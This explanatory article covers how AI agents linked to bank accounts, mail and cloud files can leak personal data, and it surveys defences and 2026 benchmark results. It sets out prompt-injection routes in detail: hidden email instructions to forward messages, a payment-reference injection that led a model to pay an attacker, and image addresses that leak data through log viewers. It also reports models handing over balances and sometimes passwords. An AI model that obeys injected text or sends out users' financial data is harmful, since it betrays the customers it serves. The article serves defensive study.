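# Data exfiltration by AI agents with access to bank accounts and personal data

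## What an AI agent can reach once it is connected to a bank or a file store

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank connection. In 2026 OpenAI, Meta and several brokers began to let customers connect such agents to their financial accounts, often alongside their mail and files. Access to past spending can help an agent give better financial advice, but it also creates a risk of data exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone who is not entitled to it. For example, an agent that can read bank statements and send mail could email the statements to such a person. How much a customer could lose depends first on what the agent can reach, which varies considerably between products.

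### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between the model, the harness around it and the tools the harness can call. By itself, the model can only take in text and produce text. The harness is software that gives the model its text and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Each tool performs one kind of action, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or fetching a list of transactions.

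Suppose someone asks an agent how much they spent on groceries in October. The harness adds the question to the context, which is all the text the model works from at that moment, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model outputs a request for the transactions tool with October's dates. The harness passes the request to the bank connection and attaches a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access. It can be a password, an access token, or an API key (a long secret string that identifies one program to another). The transactions come back as text, the harness adds them to the context, and the model either requests another tool or writes the answer. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the harness loads in later sessions, so a debt someone mentioned in May can turn up in an answer in September.

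The harness can attach the credential separately, so the credential never has to enter the model's context. The bank data must enter the context for the model to use them, so hiding the credential from the model does not protect the transactions. The context is also a single run of text that contains the user's question, the developer's instructions and whatever a stranger typed into a payment reference.

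### Three ways into a bank account

An agent can access a bank account with the customer's password, with an access token arranged by a data aggregator, or through an interface the bank has built for agents. An access token is a revocable credential that grants limited rights to an account without revealing the password. A data aggregator is a company, such as Plaid in the United States, that passes bank data to other services with the customer's consent.

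| | Customer's own password | Token through a data aggregator | Bank's own interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Everything the customer sees after signing in, and the password itself unless a password manager hides it | The accounts and kinds of data the customer agreed to share | Whatever the bank chooses to release |
| What it permits | Whatever the customer can do online, unless the bank demands a further check | Usually reading only | Reading, and at some banks trading |
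| How the customer revokes it | By changing the password | By disconnecting the service; the password stays the same | By switching off agent access in the bank's settings |

Banks have reason to dislike the password route, since an agent that signs in as the customer can do everything the customer can. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that obtain customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. Password managers make the password route somewhat safer. Anthropic describes an arrangement with the password manager 1Password that lets its agent Claude use a login the customer has approved for a single task. Claude can see which login it used, but not the password, the one-time code or the rest of the vault. Because the password never enters the model's context, the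 model cannot repeat it. The arrangement does not by itself limit what the agent can do after signing in, since the open browser session gives it the customer's full rights.

An aggregator's token reduces what an agent can reach. The customer signs in once and picks the accounts to share, and the service then holds a token for those accounts. But the customer may still share their bank password more widely than they expect. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for a feature that connects through Plaid, warns that Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even where the bank does not. This implies that some customers type their bank password into Plaid's form. In those cases, Plaid receives the password even though the agent never does.

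An aggregator's access can go beyond reading data. SnapTrade, which aggregates brokerage accounts, runs one server for read-only access, which lets an assistant see an account's data but not change anything or move money, and another that lets it preview, place and cancel orders. Customers have to check whether each product is read-only, because the same aggregator may offer both kinds of access.

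Banks and brokers that build their own connection mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services. They decide which actions the agent is permitted to take, and they can require confirmation in their own app, which the agent cannot reach.

### Mail and cloud storage

Mail and storage services also issue access tokens, and these too can grant reading and acting as separate rights. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent for consumers, who can choose whether it only reads their mail or can also send on their behalf. A cloud storage token can cover reading, editing or sharing, for a few files or the whole drive, depending on the provider. Sending and sharing deserve the closest look because each is an outbound channel, an action an agent can use to move data out.

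An agent that can read a mailbox can also reach financial data, because statements, receipts and tax forms arrive there, along with password-reset links. A safeguard on uploaded forms may not cover email, as OpenAI's tax feature shows. When a customer uploads a form during a Tax Checkup, which estimates the tax a person will owe, ChatGPT extracts the figures and aims to remove Social Security numbers before passing the figures to the model. OpenAI says the model may still receive the number from a file uploaded in another conversation or from what ChatGPT retrieves through Gmail.

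### What companies offered in 2026

The companies' own pages describe how each product is meant to work, so they are good evidence of what a customer agrees to but weak evidence of how well the limits hold under attack.

ChatGPT's personal finance feature can read a customer's financial data but cannot move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. OpenAI opened it to Pro subscribers in the United States on 15 May 2026 and to Plus subscribers in June, and it now covers free users. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature draws on balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, and cannot see full account numbers. A separate connection to Experian, a credit bureau, adds the customer's credit report and score. The finance feature's limits do not apply to third-party plugins in ChatGPT, which can support trades under their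 own terms.

Revoking that access takes more than one step. After a customer disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, and Plaid does the same with the data tied to that connection. Figures that ChatGPT has quoted stay in the conversation history until the customer deletes the conversations. ChatGPT may also keep goals and debts the customer has mentioned as "financial memories", which the customer manages separately. OpenAI cautions that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it.

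Meta's AI agent Muse went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, which also stores the data and credentials for every service the person connects. Muse gets bank data through Plaid. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) lists balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information, and does not mention permission to move money through that connection. Muse makes payments separately, and at shops outside the network of Link, Stripe's payment service, it receives a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. It can also send mail, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. Even if the bank connection is read-only, Muse therefore has several ways to send bank data out.

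Meta controls Muse's access to the internet with a second program, Sentinel, which runs separately on the same machine. Muse can suggest an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse asks about the more sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, always-on agents that also have a cloud computer and a browser. They connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to a later news item in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026).

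Scalable Capital, a bank in Munich, built its own interface through which customers can connect an AI agent of their choice. Fortune (2026) reported the launch in August and listed ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the supported assistants. An assistant can read holdings and cash balances, set price alerts and, if the customer allows it, place orders and manage savings plans. Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* describes three permission levels (read only, restricted and full access) and an off switch. Customers approve orders in the bank's app before execution, and agents never handle payments. Under those rules, an attacker who steered the assistant could propose a bad trade but could not wire money away. The rules do not cover what happens to the data after the assistant reads it. Scalable Capital states that it does not review or monitor the customer's agent and that the AI provider's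 terms govern the agent's actions.

The American broker Robinhood gives agents broad access to customers' data but limits their trading. With the service that Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May, a customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can use only the funds in it. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that a connected agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including positions, balances, transactions, order history and the account numbers that OpenAI's finance feature withholds. Moving only $200 into the agent's account therefore limits what the agent can trade with but not what it can disclose. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, trade approvals are on by default, though customers can tell an agent to trade without asking. Customers also accept the risk of how third-party AI providers use their data.

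OpenClaw has fewer fixed limits on what it can read and do than any of these products, because people install it on their own computers and set its boundaries themselves. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with products to sell, says in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that OpenClaw needs passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies, among other things, to work as designed. Websites use cookies to recognise someone who has already signed in, so a copied cookie can sometimes stand in for a password. OpenClaw's developers say that, by default, commands run on the host computer without prompts, and sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a closed-off part of the machine, is off.

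The developers justify this by saying that OpenClaw is intended as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. OpenClaw recommends separate installations with separate credentials when an agent's users do not trust one another. A built-in security audit checks whether strangers can trigger the agent and how far a malicious instruction could spread, but OpenClaw describes broad command rights as "the chosen default" for personal use, not proof of a bug. The single-operator justification fails once the agent reads mail from strangers, because the operator is then no longer the only source of instructions. Some owners have also left their installations open to the internet.

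### Four causes of loss

Exfiltration means that data have gone to someone who should not have them. Exposure means that outsiders could reach data, whether or not anyone has taken them. An internet scan can find many exposures without showing that any records were taken. Oversharing means that an agent, with no attacker involved, discloses data that its task did not require. For example, an agent booking a hotel room might mention the guest's bank balance in its message to the hotel. Because "Recovery tools restore files, not privacy", as course slides from UT Austin put it, a backup cannot repair any of these problems.

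The most discussed cause of loss is an attacker who steers the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Microsoft explains that this works because the model cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from instructions inside the data. For example, a web page might contain a recipe for leek soup and, at the bottom, a line asking any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". When a user asks an agent to summarise the recipe, the harness fetches the page and adds all its text to the context. If the injection succeeds, the summary ends with "pineapple". The attacker did not have to break into a system or steal a password, because the agent's own tool delivered the instruction.

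The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions for the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The Forum calls this injection indirect because the attacker never interacts with the agent, and reserves "direct" for malicious text that a user types in. An injected instruction can also enter the agent's memory and keep affecting its actions after the original email is gone.

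An agent can also leak data without an attacker's involvement. It may carry out an innocent request in a way the user did not intend, for example by attaching a whole bank statement when an accountant needed only one line. Software that looks for malicious text does little to prevent this, because the agent's context contains none.

Sometimes the fault is a misconfiguration, a setting that gives an agent, or outsiders who reach it, more access than its owner intended. Letting an agent send mail when the user only wanted summaries of incoming mail is a minor example. OpenClaw's broad defaults are a misconfiguration if the owner expected a confined assistant, but not if the owner chose them knowingly.

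The last cause is theft of the agent's credentials. A thief can use them without going through the model, so improving the model's behaviour would not help. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, analysed OpenClaw's code and found that the software stored access tokens and API keys in unencrypted files. Anyone able to read those files could take over the connected accounts. A thief can do less damage with a token than with a password, as long as the token grants narrow rights and the owner notices the theft in time to revoke it.

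An injection and broad permissions can combine to cause a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection that does little harm to a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions could lead to exfiltration from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. How much is lost to the same injection therefore depends on the permissions the owner granted beforehand.

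## How data can pass from an account to an outsider

Before anyone attacks or tests an agent, its owner can use a list of the agent's permissions to work out how data could reach an outsider.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that reaches the model and could have come from an attacker. An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data the attacker wants, and send it out.

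An attack of this kind needs all three elements: private data the agent can reach, untrusted content through which the attacker can give it instructions, and an outbound channel for the stolen data. Without that channel, the agent may obey the attacker but be unable to send the data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a similar analysis, in which an attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link.

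A single connection can supply all three elements. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders can see. An email account is just as risky if the agent can both read and send email, because the account contains private messages and anyone can write to it.

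Willison doubts that filters can make the combination safe, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly and a model does not respond the same way every time. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If such a filter has a 95% chance of catching each attempt independently, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, though the model might still ignore what gets through.

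### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew of a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code for the machine, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

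The compiler had the right to change that file, though the user did not. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own directory licence, and could not keep them apart. An agent with a bank connection is in a similar position, because it has whatever rights the customer granted while it reads emails from strangers who have no rights over the account.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

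That remedy may not carry over to language models. David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Unlike a database, a model has no built-in way to keep commands and data apart. David C therefore recommends limiting what a confused agent could do, and passes on a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would then have no access to the bank account. The rule is safe, but it would also stop the agent from reading a plumber's invoice and checking whether the customer had paid it.

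### Outbound channels

Sending mail is the most obvious outbound channel, but Willison calls the possible ways out "almost limitless".

A web request can carry data in its address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address with private information appended, then read that information in the website's logs. The user may see nothing, because the agent can make the request in the background while it loads an image. The chat apps Telegram and Slack also fetch linked pages to display previews. The security firm PromptArmor points out that data can therefore leave as soon as the agent replies, without a click.

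Restricting the agent to well-known sites does not fully prevent leaks through web addresses, because some of those sites redirect visitors to other sites. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public pages that was compiled without access to users' conversations. An address created to include one customer's balance would not be in the index.

An agent also sends text to an outside service when it runs a search. If it searches for mortgage deals "for someone who owes $212,000", it discloses the debt to the search provider, even if no attacker is involved. OpenAI applies its address safeguard to searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's report-writing feature, as well as to page visits. An agent can also expose data without sending anything, by copying figures into a shared file that an outsider can already open or by changing who may open the file.

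A payment can carry data in its subject line. AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on agents, includes a bank. Its payment function takes a recipient, an amount, a date and a free-text subject, according to the tool list in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces a run with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in which the user asked about spending on a New Year gift. A subject line in the transaction history contained a prompt injection. The agent paid 10.99 to the attacker's account, with the name of the user's music subscription as the subject, and then returned to the user's question.

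In that run, the bank connection alone supplied the private data, the untrusted input and the outbound channel. One run on a small model shows that the route exists, but is little evidence of how current models behave. It also suggests that a cap on payments would do little to protect privacy, because even a one-cent transfer can include a payment reference.

Data can leak through logs after the agent has finished. In PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, researchers built a mock tool for checking bank customers' identities. A prompt injection in web content made the model produce an image address containing a customer's personal and financial details. The tool blocked the answer and flagged it for review. When a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image, which sent the details to the attacker. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said in January 2026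 that it was working on a fix.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels through which an agent system can spread data: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and stored files. Data copied to a private log or memory has not yet reached an outsider.

### Counting the paths

An agent might have access to private data in a customer's bank account, mailbox and cloud file store. It might also read untrusted input from incoming mail, web pages and the references that other people write on transfers to the customer. It could then send data out through mail, web requests, search queries, shared documents and payment references.

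A path combines one input, one source and one channel. For example, an instruction on a web page could lead the agent to read the bank account and put the balance in an email. If everything passes through the same context, any of the agent's three inputs can combine with any of its three sources and any of its five channels, giving 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 paths.

| Change to the agent | Private sources | Untrusted inputs | Outbound channels | Paths |
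|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| Read-only bank access | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| No bank connection | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| No untrusted input | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No outbound channel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Read-only access removes the payment channel, which leaves 36 paths overall and reduces those for bank data from 15 to 12. An attacker can no longer make the agent pay anyone through the bank connection but can still make it email a bank statement, so read-only access protects money better than data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that reading may change nothing in a system, yet "disclosure cannot always be undone". It adds that requiring approval before the agent sends a message does not prevent disclosure through another permitted route.

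Removing every untrusted input eliminates all 45 paths, because nobody outside can then steer the agent. The agent could still send the wrong data by mistake, from any of its three private sources through any of its five outbound channels, which makes 15 possible pairs.

The multiplication also explains why checking the safety of each tool separately can miss the danger. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent with a web tool and a file tool that each work correctly but together let an attacker's page reach a local file and send its contents out. In the example above, connecting a health app as a fourth private source would add 15 paths, even if the app had no flaw.

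A count of paths does not measure how often attackers use each one or how often it works. Attackers may try some paths far more often than others, and models may obey only some injections. Only experiments and incident records can show these frequencies. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an average attack success rate of around 20% against a simulated banking agent. Read-only access removes a fifth of the paths here, but it may not cut the risk by a fifth, because an attacker needs only one path that works.

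The total also depends on how the owner groups the items on the list. Someone who counted shops and forums as separate inputs, instead of grouping them as web pages, would get 60 paths for the same agent. Only a total of zero stays the same however the items are grouped, so the count is most useful for checking whether an element is missing.

### Information-flow control

An owner who needs all three elements can try to control how they combine. Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses fixed rules to block forbidden transfers, without relying on a model to judge whether a text looks malicious. The idea is decades older than AI agents, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Denning from 1976.

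Each piece of data carries two labels. In the wording of *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the confidentiality label answers "who may observe this data?" and the integrity label "what sources influenced this data?" Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how the labels combine. If the customer and an accountant may read a bank statement, and the customer and a doctor may read a medical bill, then only the customer may read a summary of both:

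{customer, accountant} ∩ {customer, doctor} = {customer}

Integrity labels are combined just as cautiously, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context shaped a model's answer, so the basic version of the method gives the answer the combined labels of everything the model read.

Two rules then determine what the agent may do. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is authorised to read it.

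Suppose a customer asks an agent to email the October statement to the accountant. The integrity and confidentiality rules both allow this. If the agent first reads a stranger's email containing an instruction to copy in another address, the context becomes untrusted and the integrity rule blocks the message. The confidentiality rule would block it too, because the new recipient is not allowed to read the statement.

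Now suppose there is no attacker and the agent attaches the statement to a hotel booking by mistake. The integrity rule allows the message because every input was trusted, but the confidentiality rule blocks it. Some designs apply only the integrity rule to outgoing data and treat any disclosure in a trusted context as intentional. That assumption is weak for personal agents, since Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread their users even when all the data are trusted. However, if the accountant needs one line and the agent sends the whole statement, the confidentiality rule allows it because the accountant is allowed to read all of it.

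Labels that track private data can be more precise than a fixed list of permitted sites. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Flowsh* that fetching a public web address is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list must either always allow the site, which is insecure, or always block it, which is too restrictive. A labelling system can allow the request unless private data have influenced it.

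The strongest guarantee in this field is non-interference, which for confidentiality means that private data make no difference to anything an outsider can observe. If two sets of data agree in everything outsiders may see, the agent's visible behaviour must be the same for both. For example, if two customers differ only in their balance, $900 for one and $90,000 for the other, an outsider who watches the agent must not be able to tell which customer it serves. If the model answers partly at random, each visible outcome must have the same probability for both sets of data.

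The corresponding guarantee for integrity is that changes in untrusted text cannot change trusted actions. This comes close to ruling out confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally relate the guarantee to these attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying private data to an outsider but not from revealing the data through its decisions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, illustrate the difference with an agent that sends an email only if the account balance exceeds a threshold. Even if the email doesn't contain the balance, its arrival shows that the balance is above the threshold. One such test discloses little, but 20 tests with well-chosen thresholds are enough to identify any whole-dollar balance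 up to about $1 million.

Costa and colleagues reject non-interference as too restrictive for their purpose. Under it, an agent that had read anything private could use hardly any tool whose effects outsiders can see. For example, a budgeting agent could not look up savings rates after reading the customer's balance, because the search might depend on the balance.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of non-interference for a small programming language in which developers can write agents, and a computer has checked the proof. Their version makes one exception, which is that an outsider may learn something from whether the program finishes. They explain that such an exception needs care because the security checks in CaMeL, an earlier system, run inside a loop that tries again after a refusal. Whether the checks refuse an attempt can depend on private data, so repeated attempts could reveal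 a secret one bit at a time. A proof also covers only the part of the system that carries labels. A log viewer that loads images would still be a way for data to leak unless the designers had included it in that part.

### Do useful agents need all three elements?

A personal agent is useful because it reads private data, deals with the outside world and acts on what it finds, so limiting any of these abilities makes it less useful. Meta, which has since launched such an agent, proposed a compromise in its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The rule allows an agent at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and communicating externally or changing things. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval.

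Meta suggests that an email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without access to sensitive data, or by sending messages only if the recipient is trusted or the user has checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it might research mortgage rates online, then lose its internet connection before it opens the customer's statements. An instruction injected from a web page could still distort the advice, but it could not cause the agent to send the statements anywhere, provided that the connection stays off and the instruction does not remain in the agent's memory.

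Costa and colleagues weaken the objection further by separating the data a task needs from the data the planning model has to read. If a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the request already determines the action and the recipient. The planning model can pass the emails along as variables without reading them, while a second model with no tools writes the summary. An injection in the emails could spoil the summary, but it could not choose a new recipient or access the bank account.

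This does not work when the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. An agent that pays invoices from a mailbox must take the account number from a message that a stranger may have written. Labelling the number as untrusted does not establish whether it belongs to the business that is owed the money. Either the customer has to confirm the number, or the agent has to check it against a saved list of payees. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, including background work in which asking for approval is disruptive.

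Willison (2026) considers the outbound channel the easiest element to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He was commenting on Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the channel by fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. OpenAI does not promise complete protection, and in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it warns that enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of capabilities may still pose a risk.

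For personal finance, the strength of the objection depends on the agent's job. An agent that explains last month's spending needs to read the transactions, including payment references written by strangers, but it needs no outbound channel because it can answer in a chat window that loads no images or link previews. An agent that shops, negotiates bills or pays invoices needs private data, text from strangers and an outbound channel, so its safety depends on how well approvals and labels work in practice.

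## Experiments in which an attacker targets a simulated banking agent

Researchers measure how often an agent follows injected instructions by building a simulated bank, filling it with invented customer data and planting instructions in text the agent will read. No real customers are at risk, so researchers can repeat an attack hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

### The AgentDojo bank

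Much of this work uses AgentDojo, where Llama-3.1-8B paid an attacker 10.99 in the run described earlier. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the chat app Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task gives 16 × 9 = 144 test cases for the bank.

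Many of the user tasks require the agent to rely on text that someone else wrote. For example, an agent that pays a bill from a file has to find the amount and the payee in the file. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that reuses the simulated bank, classifies only four of the 16 tasks as fully specified.

AgentDojo has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

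If the bill contains an injection and the agent pays both the bill and the attacker, the run counts towards the attack success rate but not utility under attack. If the agent stops and pays nobody, the run counts towards neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

After an attack, ordinary code checks the simulated account to determine whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether money moved. The developers decided against using a second language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

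The standard attack is a message that appears to come from the user and asks the agent to do another task first. In 2024 it succeeded against GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, in 47.7% of cases when the message named both the user and the model correctly. With the wrong user name, the rate was 23.2%. This lower rate offers little reassurance when an agent reads email, because people who write to a mailbox often know whose it is. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. A weak model might try to follow the injected instructions but fail to carry them out.

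Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs of user and injection tasks across AgentDojo's four environments.

### Requests for a customer's data

Some of AgentDojo's original attacks leaked data, but only data from a source the attacker controlled. In the June 2025 study that produced the 20% average mentioned earlier, Alizadeh and colleagues targeted any data the agent had seen while working on the user's task, such as a balance or a home address.

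The attacker can put any text into the data the agent retrieves and knows how the retrieval system works. The researchers admit that this is not typical of real products. The attacker cannot change the developer's standing instructions. The user is honest and does not paste in text from dubious sources. In the injected text, the attacker instructs the agent to email them certain details before it finishes the user's task.

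The researchers compared four requests:

- the account balance and the address
- the account balance and the password
- the account balance, the password and the address
- the password alone

The experiment combined each request with the 16 user tasks, for a total of 64 cases per model, and covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most models and 40% of the time against Llama-4 (17B), a small open model. Most models also completed fewer of the user's own tasks under attack, with drops of 15 to 50 percentage points.

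Success rates varied widely between the requests, which the averages don't show. The request without a password succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama-4. The request for the password alone failed every time on every model except Llama-4. If the four requests count equally, a model with a 93% rate on one of them would average about 23% even if the other three always failed.

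Alizadeh and colleagues think the password requests probably failed because of safety training. Developers train models not to reveal passwords, and the refusals in the study described sharing one as a security risk. But a model can refuse to share a password without detecting the attack. When the injection asked for a balance and a password, models often gave the balance and refused the password in the same reply. They still treated the attacker's text as a request from their user, and were as cautious about the password as they would have been if any user had asked for one by email. Requests for a balance don't trigger the same caution because customers routinely make them.

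This protection was sometimes weaker when the injection also asked for other data. When it asked for one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 3 of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama-4 in 2 (12.5%), while the other models withheld it. When it asked for two other items, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo disclosed the password in at least one task. Each request was tested on only 16 tasks, so the ranking of the models here means little.

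Some of the counted leaks may never have reached the attacker. The researchers published their scoring rule for a wider set of requests, and it records a leak if the private value appears in the agent's answer or in the log of a tool call. An agent that printed the balance in the chat without sending it anywhere would count as a success for the attacker, even though in most products only the customer would see that answer. The study is therefore better evidence that models obey such requests than that the data reach the attacker.

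To cover more of what customers ask for, Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help write another 32 tasks, bringing the total to 48. The larger set involves more than 30 types of personal data, and they report an average attack success rate of around 15%. They ran it only on GPT-4o, so this average does not show that a wider range of tasks makes agents safer. For that model, without added defences, their tables show a rise from 7.8% on the original 16 tasks to 11.4% on the 48. The rise could be due to chance, because 7.8% is five successes in 64 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 17%.

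Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often when the user had asked for account information or a change to security settings than for a transfer. The researchers suggest that an injection works better when it resembles the user's task. If so, an agent that only answers questions about an account is a good target for data theft, even though it is a poor target for stealing money.

### What current models score

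Those six models are now old, and their successors resist injections much better on most published tests. The tests use different attacks and definitions of success, so their results cannot be used to calculate how much lower the 20% average would be with the newer models.

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, meaning that just under 3% of indirect attacks worked (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect score matters more for a bank customer, since the likely attacker is a stranger whose text the agent reads.

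Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, look better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites them from the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its own tests. No attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that model's system card, reports that robustness improved again with Fable 5.1 in September.

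PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test published in November 2026, gives higher figures. In the test, agents carry out long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor bases the injections on attacks its researchers have found in real products. The table gives the results for eight of the 22 models.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
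|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The average rate across the 21 models in the original release was 34.9%. This average gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one, so it does not measure the risk to a typical customer. The rates also include attacks aimed at ransomware or unauthorised changes to a system, so they do not measure data theft alone.

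Claude Opus 5 had no failures in Anthropic's browser test but a 10.0% failure rate in FrontierBreach. Both results can be correct, since the tasks and attacks were different. Each organisation also has a commercial interest in its own figure, because Anthropic sells the model and PromptArmor sells protection against the attacks. The published failure rates for GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude 5 models range from 0% to 10%, and the upper end is well above what a bank would tolerate if an attacker could try without limit.

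In 2024, more capable models were easier to attack, but that pattern no longer holds among the most capable models. Four of the five models that PromptArmor labels "frontier" had the lowest rates in the test. Newer versions are not always safer, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3 by more than the margins of error.

How an agent interacts with a computer can affect its security as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat describes two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A score from a coding test is therefore not a reliable guide to the risk for a customer whose agent signs in to the bank's website through a browser.

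### How small rates add up

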